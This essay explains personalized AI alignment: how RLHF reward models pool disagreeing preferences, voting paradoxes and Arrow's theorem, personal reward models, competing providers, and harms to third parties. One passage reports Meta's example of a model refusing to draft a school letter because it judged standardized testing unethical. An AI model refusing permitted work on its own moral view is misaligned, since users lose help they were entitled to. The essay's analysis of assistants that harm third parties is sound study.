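# Personalized AI Alignment and Its Effects on Third Parties

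## Background: one model for many users

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Personalized alignment fits a system to each user's preferences, while the more common practice is to fit it once to the combined preferences of many people and give everyone the same system. The debate over personalization mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because one model may answer hundreds of millions of people who disagree about what a good answer is.

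Some researchers argue that giving each user a separate model removes the need to decide whose preferences a model should follow. The usual objection is that an AI system's output also affects third parties, meaning anyone other than the user who asked for it. An email complaining about a neighbor, for example, affects both its recipient and the neighbor. Judging either claim requires knowing how developers currently turn preferences into model behavior and what is lost when they pool those preferences.

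### From comparisons to behavior

Nobody can write down in advance what makes an answer good for every possible question, but most people can look at two answers and pick the better one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard procedure that exploits this, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer shows annotators pairs of answers to the same prompt and records their choices. The developer then fits a reward model to these records: a program that gives any answer y a numerical score r(y), including answers no annotator ever saw. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

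P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If the scores are 2 and 1, the higher-scored option has a chance of 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73 percent, and a gap of 3 raises that to about 95 percent. Fitting the model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

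Next the developer uses the reward model to adjust the language model. Training raises the probability of high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the ideal case the result has a simple form:

new probability of y ∝ original probability of y × e^(β·r(y))

Here β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores.

### What pooling does to disagreement

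The procedure treats annotators as interchangeable, so it counts disagreement between them as noise around one true score. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives a simple case where this goes wrong. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer answers with caveats. A pooled reward model, meaning a single model fitted to everyone's comparisons, can record only that direct answers win 60 percent of the time. That corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41.

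Suppose the original language model gave both kinds of answer equally often. The trained model then gives direct answers 60 percent of the time with β = 1, 88 percent with β = 5, and 98 percent with β = 10. A modest majority among annotators has become near-uniform behavior in the model, and the people who wanted caveats almost never get them.

Lowering β does not solve the problem. If a single model gives direct answers with probability p, regardless of who is asking, then the larger group (60 percent of users) gets what it wants with probability p and the smaller group with probability 1 − p. Averaged over all users, the chance of a match is 0.4 + 0.2p, which is at most 60 percent.

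Pooling sometimes favors a compromise answer, though for a bad reason. With unlimited data and no limits on the score it can give each answer, the pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is how often a random annotator prefers the answer to a random rival. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the matching voting rule in the eighteenth century. The model ranks answers this way because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its observed one. Otherwise, a small change to that answer's score would improve the fit.

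*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) uses an example to show what kind of answer this favors. A third of its hypothetical users strongly prefer long summaries (long 4, medium 1, short 0), a third strongly prefer short ones (short 4, medium 1, long 0), and a third mildly prefer medium ones (medium 1, the others 0). Long and short summaries each average 4/3 across users and medium ones average 1, yet the Borda ranking puts medium first. This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. A preference of strength 1 wins 73 percent of comparisons and one of strength 3 wins 95 percent, so tripling the strength only about doubles the lead over an even split. Medium wins by well under one percentage point here, but a large β would magnify the margin.

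The effect also appears outside toy examples. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle, and estimated scores for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda winner ranked second or third in every group, while a different option had the highest average score.

### Three users and a circular vote

With two answers there is at least a majority to follow. Add a third and even that can disappear. Take three users who rank three styles of answer:

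| User | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | terse | detailed | cautious |
| B | detailed | cautious | terse |
| C | cautious | terse | detailed |

Users A and C prefer terse to detailed, A and B prefer detailed to cautious, and B and C prefer cautious to terse. Whichever style the model adopts, two of the three users would prefer the same alternative. The majority's preferences are circular even though each user's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with it.

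No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A two-to-one win corresponds to a score gap of ln 2, about 0.69, so the score would have to drop by 0.69 at each step from terse to detailed, detailed to cautious, and cautious back to terse, which is impossible. If the three pairs come up equally often, the best fit gives all three styles the same score, and training on that score does not change the language model.

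*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's preferences if and only if they contain no such circle. It also proves that with three or more annotators whose rankings are fairly random, the chance of at least one circle approaches certainty as the number of candidate answers grows. Real tastes have more structure than that. Suppose answers differed only in length, and each user liked answers less the further they were from that user's ideal length. Majority voting among an odd number of users would then always produce a consistent ranking, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. His result doesn't apply to A, B and C. Their three styles don't line up on any one scale, since whichever style we put in the middle is somebody's last choice.

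### Arrow's theorem and how far it reaches

Majority voting is only one method of aggregation, that is, of combining many people's preferences into one ranking, score or decision. The natural response is to look for a better method. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method that works from rankings alone can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
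- It always yields a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- There is no dictator, meaning no one person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
- The group's ranking of x against y depends only on how individuals rank x against y, and not on where they put some third option.

Majority voting fails the second condition. Copying A's ranking every time would satisfy everything except the fourth.

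Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied the theorem to RLHF directly. Later writers have mostly been more careful. Gârbacea uses it as motivation but grants that its formal conditions do not carry over as they stand, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls such results "suggestive but not directly dispositive". The main reason is that Arrow's methods take in rankings, while reward models work with numerical scores, which can express the strength of a preference as well as its direction. Suppose A, B and C could report strengths on a common scale:

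| Style | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terse | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| detailed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cautious | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the circle is gone and terse has the highest total. Arrow left such numbers out on purpose. He thought it made "no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another, and the table shows what worried him. Multiplying C's column by three leaves C's ranking unchanged, but cautious then beats terse by 3.5 to 3, so the result depends on whether C really cares three times as much.

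Many economists have accepted that burden. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way around Arrow's impossibility theorem is to use richer information about well-being than rankings. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies adding up users' rewards with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which derives the sum of utilities from assumptions about rational choice under risk and equal treatment of individuals.

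A pooled reward model doesn't compute that sum, however. Developers fit it to anonymous choices, which leave out much of how strongly users feel. Halpern and colleagues point out that an even split could come from a population that doesn't care or from two camps with strong and opposite views. The model instead averages win rates, which violate Arrow's last condition. In the earlier circular vote, if the developer happens to sample detailed answers twice as often as each of the other two styles, terse answers come first, with an average win rate of 54 percent against 50 for detailed and 46 for cautious (counting a style's meeting with itself as a tie). No user's preferences have changed, but terse answers are now compared more often with detailed ones, which they usually beat.

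Every method of pooling preferences into one reward model determines whose preferences are overridden when users disagree, even if nobody consciously chose the method. This is a weaker claim than saying that pooled reward models are impossible, which Arrow's theorem doesn't show.

### Pareto efficiency

Pareto efficiency is a standard that doesn't require weighing one person against another. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other available outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. All three styles meet this standard for A, B and C. Switching from terse to detailed, for instance, helps B but hurts the other two. A fourth style that everyone ranked last would fail. The standard rules out wasteful choices but doesn't resolve real conflicts between people. A Pareto efficient outcome can also be grossly unfair, since always choosing A's favorite style is Pareto efficient.

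*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons can score one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other. This can happen when the model computes all its scores from a limited set of features with one shared set of weights, because a weight that helps fit thousands of other comparisons can reverse the order of a pair on which everyone agrees. Setting each answer's score separately would avoid this, but such a model couldn't score an answer it hadn't seen before. The theorem doesn't show how common these cases are.

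### How developers build personal reward models

The alternative is to stop pooling. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the goal as a reward function with one extra slot, r(x, y, u): how well answer y to prompt x suits user u. Each user then gets whatever behavior scores highest for that user. A gets terse answers, B detailed ones and C cautious ones, and nobody holds a vote. (Whether this ends the conflict or moves it elsewhere is what the dispute is about.)

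A bigger general-purpose reward model does not seem to be a substitute for a personalized one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models predict the preferences of individual users. In one family of models, the 20-billion-parameter version did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version in all three subject areas.

Developers could train a complete model for every user, but Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) judge in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* that this would take too much computing power to be practical. Developers therefore tend to keep one large shared model and add something small for each user. A low-rank adapter is a small set of extra parameters, typically under 1 percent of the model's total, which the developer trains on one user's data while leaving the shared model unchanged. A user embedding is a list of numbers that represents the user and is given to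 the model as an extra input. Users with similar tastes have similar lists. Some systems train nothing per user and instead put the user's past choices or stated wishes into the prompt.

Another method gives each user a set of weights on shared components. In the three-user example, the components could be brevity and caution, with terse rated (1, 0), detailed (0, 0) and cautious (0.5, 1). A's weights are 1 and −1, B's are −1 and 0, and C's are 1 and 1. Multiplying each rating by the user's weight and adding the results gives the scores in the table of strengths above. For example, A's score for cautious is 1 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = −0.5. Two numbers per user are enough to reproduce all three rankings, which a single pooled score cannot do.

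Having only a few weights to fit per user matters because data is scarce. According to Gârbacea, even well-resourced projects have no more than hundreds of thousands of comparisons in total, and a single user may supply only a handful. A handful can be enough to fit two weights, but not millions of parameters. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that learns the shared components from everyone's comparisons and each user's weights from that user's own comparisons. For a new user, the system keeps the components learned from other people's data and fits only the weights. Park and colleagues also analyze a coarser option, which sorts users into clusters with one reward model each. With larger clusters, each model has more data to learn from but fits each member less closely.

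Either way, a personal reward model is learned in large part from other people's preferences. The guarantees that Park and colleagues prove for shared components assume that users' preferences vary enough to reveal every dimension of taste that matters. If almost nobody else cares about a quality that one user values, such as whether an answer makes sense when a screen reader speaks it aloud, the shared components may include no rating for it. The model then can't be personalized to give that quality more weight.

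## The case that personal reward models remove the conflict

Gârbacea compares training one model for everyone to designing a single shoe size for all humans. If a factory could make only one size, people with different feet would have to fight over it. Factories make many sizes, so nobody holds a vote. The case for personal reward models applies the same reasoning to AI:

1. Users conflict over how an AI system should behave because one model has to serve all of them.
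2. Each user can have a separate model.
3. Each user's preferences concern only what that user's own model does.
4. So every user can have the behavior they like best, and nobody needs to combine one person's preferences with another's.

### Three users, three models

When A, B and C had to share a model, there were three possible outcomes, and majority voting went round in a circle. With three models, an outcome is a list of three styles, one for each user. There are 27 such lists, and the old outcomes are the three in which everyone gets the same style. Here they are again with the strengths of preference from before, alongside the list in which each user gets their first choice:

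| Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone terse | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| everyone detailed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| everyone cautious | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A terse, B detailed, C cautious | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

In every column, the number in the bottom row is at least as high as in any other outcome. Moving there from "everyone terse" leaves A equally well off and makes B and C better off. "Everyone terse" was Pareto efficient when the users had to share one model, but it no longer is when they can have separate models.

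With personal reward models, A loses nothing when C gains, so nobody has to weigh one against the other. Tripling C's column, which changed the winner from terse to cautious under a shared model, has no effect here.

The first three rows still form a circle, with two of the three users preferring detailed to cautious, and so on around. But the circle no longer matters, because no user would pick any of those rows over the fourth. This doesn't refute Arrow's theorem, which concerns methods that must rank every option whatever people's preferences are. A, B and C only need to find the top option, and their preferences are of a special kind that makes this easy.

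The general version is short. Write an outcome as a list (x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is what user i's model does. Suppose user i cares only about xᵢ, so that i's utility for the whole list is some function vᵢ(xᵢ). Let xᵢ* be the behavior that user i likes best. Then for any other list and for every user i,

vᵢ(xᵢ*) ≥ vᵢ(xᵢ).

The list of favorites (x₁*, …, xₙ*) is therefore at least as good for everyone as any other list. This is a much stronger property than Pareto efficiency, which many outcomes can satisfy. The choice of aggregation method also becomes irrelevant, because adding up utilities, looking only at the worst-off user and holding a majority vote all permit this list.

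The proof assumes that the list of favorites is available (premise 2) and that each user's utility depends on one entry of the list (premise 3). It doesn't use premise 1, which is a claim about where the conflict came from.

### From pooled models to personal ones

Gârbacea calls personalization a "genuine Pareto improvement" because it serves users with minority tastes much better and users with majority tastes no worse. In the earlier example, the pooled model with β = 10 gave direct answers 98 percent of the time and caveated ones 2 percent. If each group had its own model that always gave the kind of answer the group wanted, the minority would get its preferred answer 98 percentage points more often, and the majority 2 points more often.

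In practice, personal reward models could leave the majority worse off. For someone with common tastes, a pooled model is fitted to the choices of thousands of similar people, and a personal model fitted to a handful of that user's own choices may be less accurate. Gârbacea reports that personalized models beat non-personalized ones by 15 to 30 percent on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized language tasks. That supports the claim that personalization helps overall, but an average can't establish a Pareto improvement, which requires that nobody does worse. As a safeguard, Gârbacea proposes that a model behave conservatively when it is unsure what its user wants, for instance by asking.

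The rest of Gârbacea's case is about fairness and autonomy. Pooled models reflect the tastes of the English-speaking, Western and educated people who dominate the training data, and everyone else has to live with their norms or keep rewriting prompts to get around them. Gârbacea answers the objection that most users seem satisfied by arguing that these users have never had a personalized model to compare with, and that a high average can hide a badly served minority.

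Gârbacea also cites a finding that prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70 percent more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions, and takes it as a sign that pooled training suppresses diversity of opinion. But the neutrality may instead come from the guidance given to the people who rate models' answers. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of the company's guidance to its raters. A model trained on ratings that followed this guidance would be neutral even if all the raters had the same opinions.

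In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra combines Arrow's theorem on the limits of pooling preferences with one by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen's theorem shows that no method of group choice can always respect both unanimous preferences and two people's rights over their own private affairs. Mishra concludes that any model trained by democratic feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect, and that developers should build a family of models, each aligned to a particular group or task. For example, a classroom assistant could avoid racist language, suitably defined, but its developers shouldn't expect it to suit the same users on gender, nationality or politics if they didn't consider those during training.

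This inference stops at groups, but the same problem can arise within a group. If A, B and C are all teachers and a developer builds one model for teachers, the voting circle returns. Arrow's theorem applies to any group of two or more people choosing among three or more options, so a smaller group escapes it only if its members' preferences happen to be compatible. A group of one always escapes it, because it is harmless for one person to be dictator over themselves. Mishra's reasoning therefore leads beyond narrow alignment to a separate model for each person. But it can't show that separate models do any better, because a theorem about the failures of pooling preferences doesn't tell us whether people will be content with what other people's models do.

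### Competing providers

Gârbacea and Mishra assume that the developer wants the model to serve its user. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. One of their examples is a drug manufacturer that offers doctors a diagnostic AI system and wants it to recommend the company's own products. They ask whether competition between such providers could still leave users well served.

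In their model, each provider first commits to a way of conversing with each user, which can differ between users. Each user then picks a provider, has the conversation and takes an action, such as prescribing a drug. User i's payoff is uᵢ(aᵢ, y), where aᵢ is the user's action and y is the state of the world, such as which drug works. A provider's payoff can depend on the actions of all the users.

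The main theorem needs a condition called Weak Market Alignment, which has two parts:

- A provider's payoff is a sum of separate parts, one for each user. What it wants from one user doesn't depend on what another user does.
- Each user's payoff is a weighted sum of the providers' parts for that user, with no negative weights. Any provider that counts in this sum must also care to some degree about what that user does.

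The user's interests only have to be a mixture of the interests of some set of providers in the market, so no single provider has to share the user's goals.

The theorem says that in any Nash equilibrium, where no provider could do better by changing only its own behavior, every user does at least as well as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what the qualifying providers all know. If the two conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the errors.

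For example, suppose a user's payoff is the average of two providers' payoffs. The user currently takes an action worth 0.8 to the first provider and 0.2 to the second, so the user gets 0.5. A more honest conversation would lead to an action worth 0.6 and 0.8, giving the user 0.7. An average can rise only if at least one of its parts rises, and here the second provider would gain 0.6. That provider can offer the honest conversation to this user alone, and the user will switch to it while nothing changes for other users, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

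Personalization adds the words "to this user alone." Collina and colleagues prove that if each provider must offer everyone the same model, the guarantee can fail completely. Their counterexample, with numbers filled in, has two providers who know which of 11 equally likely options is correct and two users who don't. A user gets 1 for choosing correctly, 0 for choosing wrongly and 0.1 for declining to choose. A blind guess is worth 1/11, about 0.09, so an uninformed user declines. The first provider gets 1/3 if user 1 chooses correctly and 2/3 if user 2 declines. The second provider gets 1/3 if user 2 chooses correctly and 2/3 if user 1 declines.

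With a shared model, informing one user informs both, and a provider that tells the truth lowers its own payoff from 2/3 to 1/3. Both providers revealing nothing is an equilibrium, and it gives each user a payoff of 0.1. With personal models, the first provider informs user 1, the second informs user 2, and both users get 1. The providers get 1/3 each, half of what they get when both reveal nothing. Collina and colleagues liken this to an older result in economics, in which firms that can set a separate price for each customer compete away their profits.

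The theorem adds to the argument by replacing a well-meaning developer with self-interested ones, but it assumes premise 3 rather than proving it. The payoff uᵢ(aᵢ, y) doesn't include any other user's action. Collina and colleagues explicitly use this fact to show that a new user with arbitrary preferences can enter the market without weakening anyone else's guarantee. Suppose the new user has an excellent personal assistant and uses it to write false complaints about user 1. User 1's guarantee still holds, because user 1's payoff doesn't account for the complaints.

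Collina and colleagues also checked their conditions against survey data, with demographic groups as the users and existing language models as the providers. They found that mixtures of the models' payoffs approximated the groups' payoffs well, and that the approximation improved as they added more models. But they defined a group's payoff from an answer as the share of the group that gives that answer, which can't depend on what other groups do. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether real users affect one another.

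### What OpenAI and Meta have said

Two large developers have publicly favored letting users decide what values an AI system follows. In a 2023 post, OpenAI wrote that AI should be "customizable by each user up to limits defined by society" and announced an upgrade to let users customize ChatGPT's behavior. It accepted that the system would produce things that other people, including OpenAI, strongly disagreed with. It also warned that extreme customization could enable malicious uses and produce AIs that "mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". OpenAI wanted many decisions about default behavior and hard limits to be made collectively, so people would still have to aggregate their preferences about the limits, though not about each answer.

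OpenAI has since put its policy into the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI promised users and developers that they could "fully customize model behavior" within rules set by the company. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if users ask the model to roast them, it should generally go along, despite a default rule against abuse, but if they ask for help making a bomb, it should refuse whatever they prefer. Premise 3 is close to true of the roast, which is aimed at the person who asked for it, and plainly false of the bomb.

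The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated October 29, 2026, is organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The value of care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style could follow users' preferences more closely. The article also reports that OpenAI says its deployed models don't yet fully match the document. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*,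 compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

So users now have more say over style, but OpenAI still writes the values. The 2023 post offered more in its heading, "Define your AI's values", even with the qualifier "within broad bounds".

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter published in July 2025, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone an AI of more than human ability. People would "direct it towards what they value in their own lives". The phrase "in their own lives" is close to premise 3. But Zuckerberg also hoped that people would use this AI to "improve the world in the directions they choose", and people disagree a good deal about which directions would improve it.

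Zuckerberg restated the position in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, notes that he had made nearly the same case in a newspaper article two weeks earlier. Meta's essay defines alignment as ensuring that agents "share a person's goals and values, not our company's", within legal and safety boundaries. It criticizes the usual approach with the example of a model that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing was unethical.

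But Zuckerberg writes that no technology can align with "everyone's opposing interests and values at once", and relies instead on a balance of power between many agents. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. The two sides in a lawsuit would still want opposite verdicts, so they couldn't both get their favorite outcome. Meta has therefore kept the separate models but given up the conclusion that everyone can have what they like best, and it predicts that competition will produce good results anyway. The courtroom is an imperfect example of this, because trials are fair partly because a judge applies rules that neither side chose.

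### How separate the models really are

Premise 2 has good engineering support. Gârbacea cites a system called S-LoRA that runs thousands of adapters at once on a single graphics processor, which makes it realistic to give very many users their own adapter. But all of those adapters modify the same underlying model, which limits how much each user's version can differ from the others.

Suppose C wants cautious answers and has a perfect personal reward model: 1.5 for cautious, 1 for terse and 0 for detailed. Before any personal training, the shared model gives cautious answers 1 percent of the time, terse ones 60 percent and detailed ones 39 percent. The training formula multiplies each starting probability by e^(β·r). With β = 1, C gets cautious answers about 2 percent of the time and terse ones 79 percent. With β = 10, cautious answers rise to 71 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes a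 β of about 14. Training that hard moves the model far from its starting point, which the penalty for drifting is meant to prevent, and magnifies any errors in an imperfect reward model. The starting probabilities come from text and feedback that other people supplied, so C's answers still depend partly on those people even when the personal reward model is flawless.

New users are also pooled. When A, B and C first sign up, the system can't tell them apart, so it has to start all three with the same style, which brings back the voting circle. The problem fades as they give feedback, but it remains for anyone who never does.

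In the scheme that Park and colleagues describe, other people's data can also change A's scores later, when the developer re-estimates the shared components with new feedback from B, even if A's tastes haven't changed. Their guarantees depend on the assumption that each user's true preferences can be expressed exactly as a set of weights on those components. Gârbacea describes a related design that splits the reward into a universal part and a part for each user. Somebody has to decide what counts as universal quality, and that decision applies even to users who disagree with it.

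Limited computing power is also a problem, because the proof assumed that any combination of behaviors is available. Suppose a terse answer takes one unit of computing power, a cautious answer two and a detailed answer three. Giving A, B and C their favorites takes six units, so if the developer has only five, one of them won't get their favorite. Meta plans to auction extra computing power to people who want to pay for it. An auction is a sensible way to divide a scarce resource, but it is also a way to settle conflicts between users, which separate models were supposed to make unnecessary.

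A personal model that moves only part of the way toward C's favorite is still better for C than one that doesn't move at all, and more feedback, better training and cheaper computing would all reduce the pooling that remains. If premise 2 were the argument's only weak point, the conclusion would be roughly right and would become more accurate over time.

### The premise that carries the argument

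Premise 3 says that each person cares only about what their own model does. This is a claim about people, so better technology doesn't make it any truer. Without it, we can't replace i's utility for the whole list with vᵢ(xᵢ), as the proof does. The list of favorites then need not be best for everyone, and it may not even be Pareto efficient.

The premise is more plausible for some tasks than for others. When A asks for a terse explanation of a tax rule, B and C have no reason to mind. Gârbacea's main examples of personalization are like this (technical depth, formality, level of detail), and Gârbacea would not personalize behavior that affects other people. The premise is much less plausible when A asks for help with a letter, a lawsuit or a political campaign, because these are meant to affect other people.

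The list (x₁, …, xₙ) also has entries only for users. In the earlier example of an email complaining about a neighbor, the proof doesn't count the neighbor's interests at all if the neighbor has never used an AI system.

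## How the conflict returns as effects on other people

Critics of personal reward models usually reply that losses like the neighbor's are common and sometimes serious. Economists call such losses externalities, or spillovers, and have worked out which externalities make an outcome inefficient. That distinction matters here because almost everything people do affects somebody else.

### What counts as an externality

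The classic definition of such effects comes from the British economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. A person who provides a paid service to a customer incidentally helps or harms other people. The provider has no way to charge those who benefit, and those who are harmed have no way to claim compensation. (Pigou deals separately with effects on rival producers.) The definition fits a commercial AI system well enough, since the developer sells a service to the user and the neighbor has to deal with the complaint.

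The word "incidentally" is too narrow for AI, though, because a user may want the neighbor to suffer. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) leaves it out. Under its definition, an AI system creates an externality whenever it affects people without their agreement and without compensation from the beneficiary, so deliberate harm counts too.

In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine defined externalities more formally. As the economics newsletter Knowledge Problem summarizes their definition, an externality exists when an activity that one person controls affects another person's utility. In the notation used for personal models, this means that user i's utility, uᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ), depends on at least one entry other than xᵢ. Premise 3 is therefore the assumption that there are no externalities between users.

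Buchanan and Stubblebine thought only some externalities were problems. As Marciano (2010) recounts in *Why markets do not fail*, they called an externality Pareto-relevant if someone could change the activity, possibly with a payment, so that the affected person was better off and the acting person no worse off. The blog Offsetting Behaviour (2012) gives the example of a T-shirt that bothers other people. If changing it would cost the wearer $100 and the others would pay at most $20 to avoid the annoyance, they can't offer enough to make changing worthwhile, so the outcome is efficient even though they stay annoyed. If they would pay up to $150, they could give the wearer $120 to change and everyone would gain, so the externality would be Pareto-relevant.

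The same test applies to benefits. Knowledge Problem describes a keen gardener whose flowers please the whole street. A neighbor might pay $20 for more of them, but if the gardener has already planted so much that $20 wouldn't buy another flower bed, the payment would only transfer money. Buchanan and Stubblebine concluded that an externality alone doesn't justify intervention. Korinek and Balwit agree that the aim is to take externalities properly into account, which usually doesn't mean eliminating them. Many complaints about other people's AI use are probably of the T-shirt kind. If A's assistant writes curt emails that save A an hour a day and mildly irritate the recipients, it may be best overall for the recipients to put up with them.

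Losses caused by price changes need separate treatment. Suppose A's assistant is so good at finding apartments that its bids push the going rent from $1,000 to $1,100. C pays $100 more without having agreed to it, but C's landlord gains that $100. Economists call this a pecuniary externality. Lagueux's *Learning from the debate on externalities* traces how they came to distinguish such effects from genuine externalities in a debate that ran from the 1920s to the 1940s. When a growing industry bids up the price of something it buys, the other buyers' losses are the sellers' gains, and society as a whole bears no extra cost.

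People's intuitions about this boundary are hard to justify. Lagueux reports an example from the economist Harold Demsetz. A factory installs a furnace that burns cheaper coal. If the smoke dirties nearby houses, their owners lose money and we tend to think that someone should do something. If the furnace instead lets the factory drive a competitor out of business, and local demand for housing falls, the owners may lose just as much, yet we aren't concerned. Demsetz thought the two cases differed only in how much it would cost to make and enforce a deal. Korinek and Balwit still consider effects that work through prices, because it matters who bears them. AI systems that replace workers can lower wages, and a society that cares about inequality may object even if employers gain as much as workers lose.

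### What a user's assistant can do to other people

Leaving prices aside, the harmful spillovers from a personal assistant come in four kinds:

- The user may want the harm, as when someone asks for a humiliating fake image of a colleague.
- The harm may be a side effect of something innocent. An assistant that records conversations so that its user can remember names also records everyone the user talks to.
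- Many users may crowd something with limited capacity. Marciano describes an early example from Buchanan, who pointed out in 1952 that each extra driver on a congested highway makes the road worse for all the others.
- Assistants may change something that everybody shares, such as how far people trust photographs. Korinek and Balwit's example is a system that creates echo chambers and damages democratic processes.

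(Merely disapproving of what other people do with their models in private is a separate matter.)

Better personalization affects each kind differently. When the user wants the harm, a more accurate reward model makes the assistant better at causing it. Side effects are easier to reduce, since a considerate user who learns about the recordings may want them to stop, and the model can learn that from the user's feedback. Consideration does much less to reduce crowding, because the highway is almost as full when one driver stays home. It does equally little to prevent damage to shared things, which can also last longer. People who have stopped trusting photographs may not start again once the fakes stop, whereas a traffic jam clears when the drivers go home.

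Spillovers can also be good. Korinek and Balwit mention tools for scientific discovery, which may benefit society far more than they benefit their developers. An assistant aligned only with its user will tend to produce too little benefit for other people and too much harm, because its decisions give no weight to effects on them.

### Two job applicants

Suppose A and B are looking for the same kind of job. Each has an assistant that can either send a few careful applications or flood employers with hundreds. Flooding gets the sender noticed more often, but it buries the other person's applications. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

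| | B sends a few | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends a few** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A floods** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B doesn't flood, A gets 4 by flooding and 3 by not flooding. If B floods, A gets 2 by flooding and 1 by not flooding. Flooding is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two assistants that serve their users perfectly will both flood, and each user will get 2. Both users would get 3 if neither assistant flooded, so giving both their favorite behavior isn't even Pareto efficient. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

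In the table, each applicant starts with 3, gains 1 by flooding, and loses 2 if the other floods. The applicants' total therefore falls from 6 to 5 if one floods and to 4 if both do, whereas a pure price effect would only move money from one person to another. Employers, who aren't in the table, also lose time.

The problem remains with more applicants. If the last part of the rule becomes "minus 2 times the share of other applicants who flood" and there are 1,001 applicants, one person's flood leaves each of the others 0.002 worse off, which nobody would notice. But the total loss across the 1,000 others is still 2, and if everyone floods, everyone again ends up with 2 instead of 3.

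A personal reward model can't detect this problem, however much data it has. If asked, A will always choose flooding over holding back, and will be right to. A would also prefer both applicants holding back to both flooding, but the comparisons never include that choice, because A's assistant controls only A's applications. Even if A told the assistant about this preference, a loyal assistant should still flood, because holding back alone would lose A a point and wouldn't restrain B.

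A and B have equally capable assistants, which is the balance of power that Meta relies on, and this is how each ends up with 2. If only A had an assistant that could flood, A would get 4 and B would get 1, so equal access is fairer but lowers the total from 5 to 4. The competition between providers that Collina and colleagues studied doesn't help either. A provider whose assistant showed restraint would lose users, because either A or B could gain a point by switching to an assistant that floods.

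### A humiliating fake image

In the job example, everyone would agree that the outcome is bad. But a user might ask for a humiliating fake image of someone. If the assistant makes it, the user gains 3 and the target loses 10. If it refuses, both get 0. Neither outcome is better for both people, so both are Pareto efficient, and the Pareto standard gives no basis for choosing between them.

Somebody has to weigh the user's gain against the target's loss. The payoffs add up to −7 with the image and 0 without it, and the worse-off person gets −10 with it and 0 without it, so the image is worse by either measure. Addition would favor the image only if we counted the user's interests more than three and a third times as heavily as the target's. The case is easy, but deciding it still requires a comparison between people, and the main attraction of personal models was that they avoided such comparisons.

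Payoffs alone can't always determine whether the assistant should help. Suppose the user instead publishes an honest review of a dishonest builder, and the user gains 3 while the builder loses 10. The payoffs are the same as before, but many people would want the assistant to help because they think customers are entitled to warn each other and a cheat has no right to a good reputation. This is also a collective judgment, but it is harder to put into a formula.

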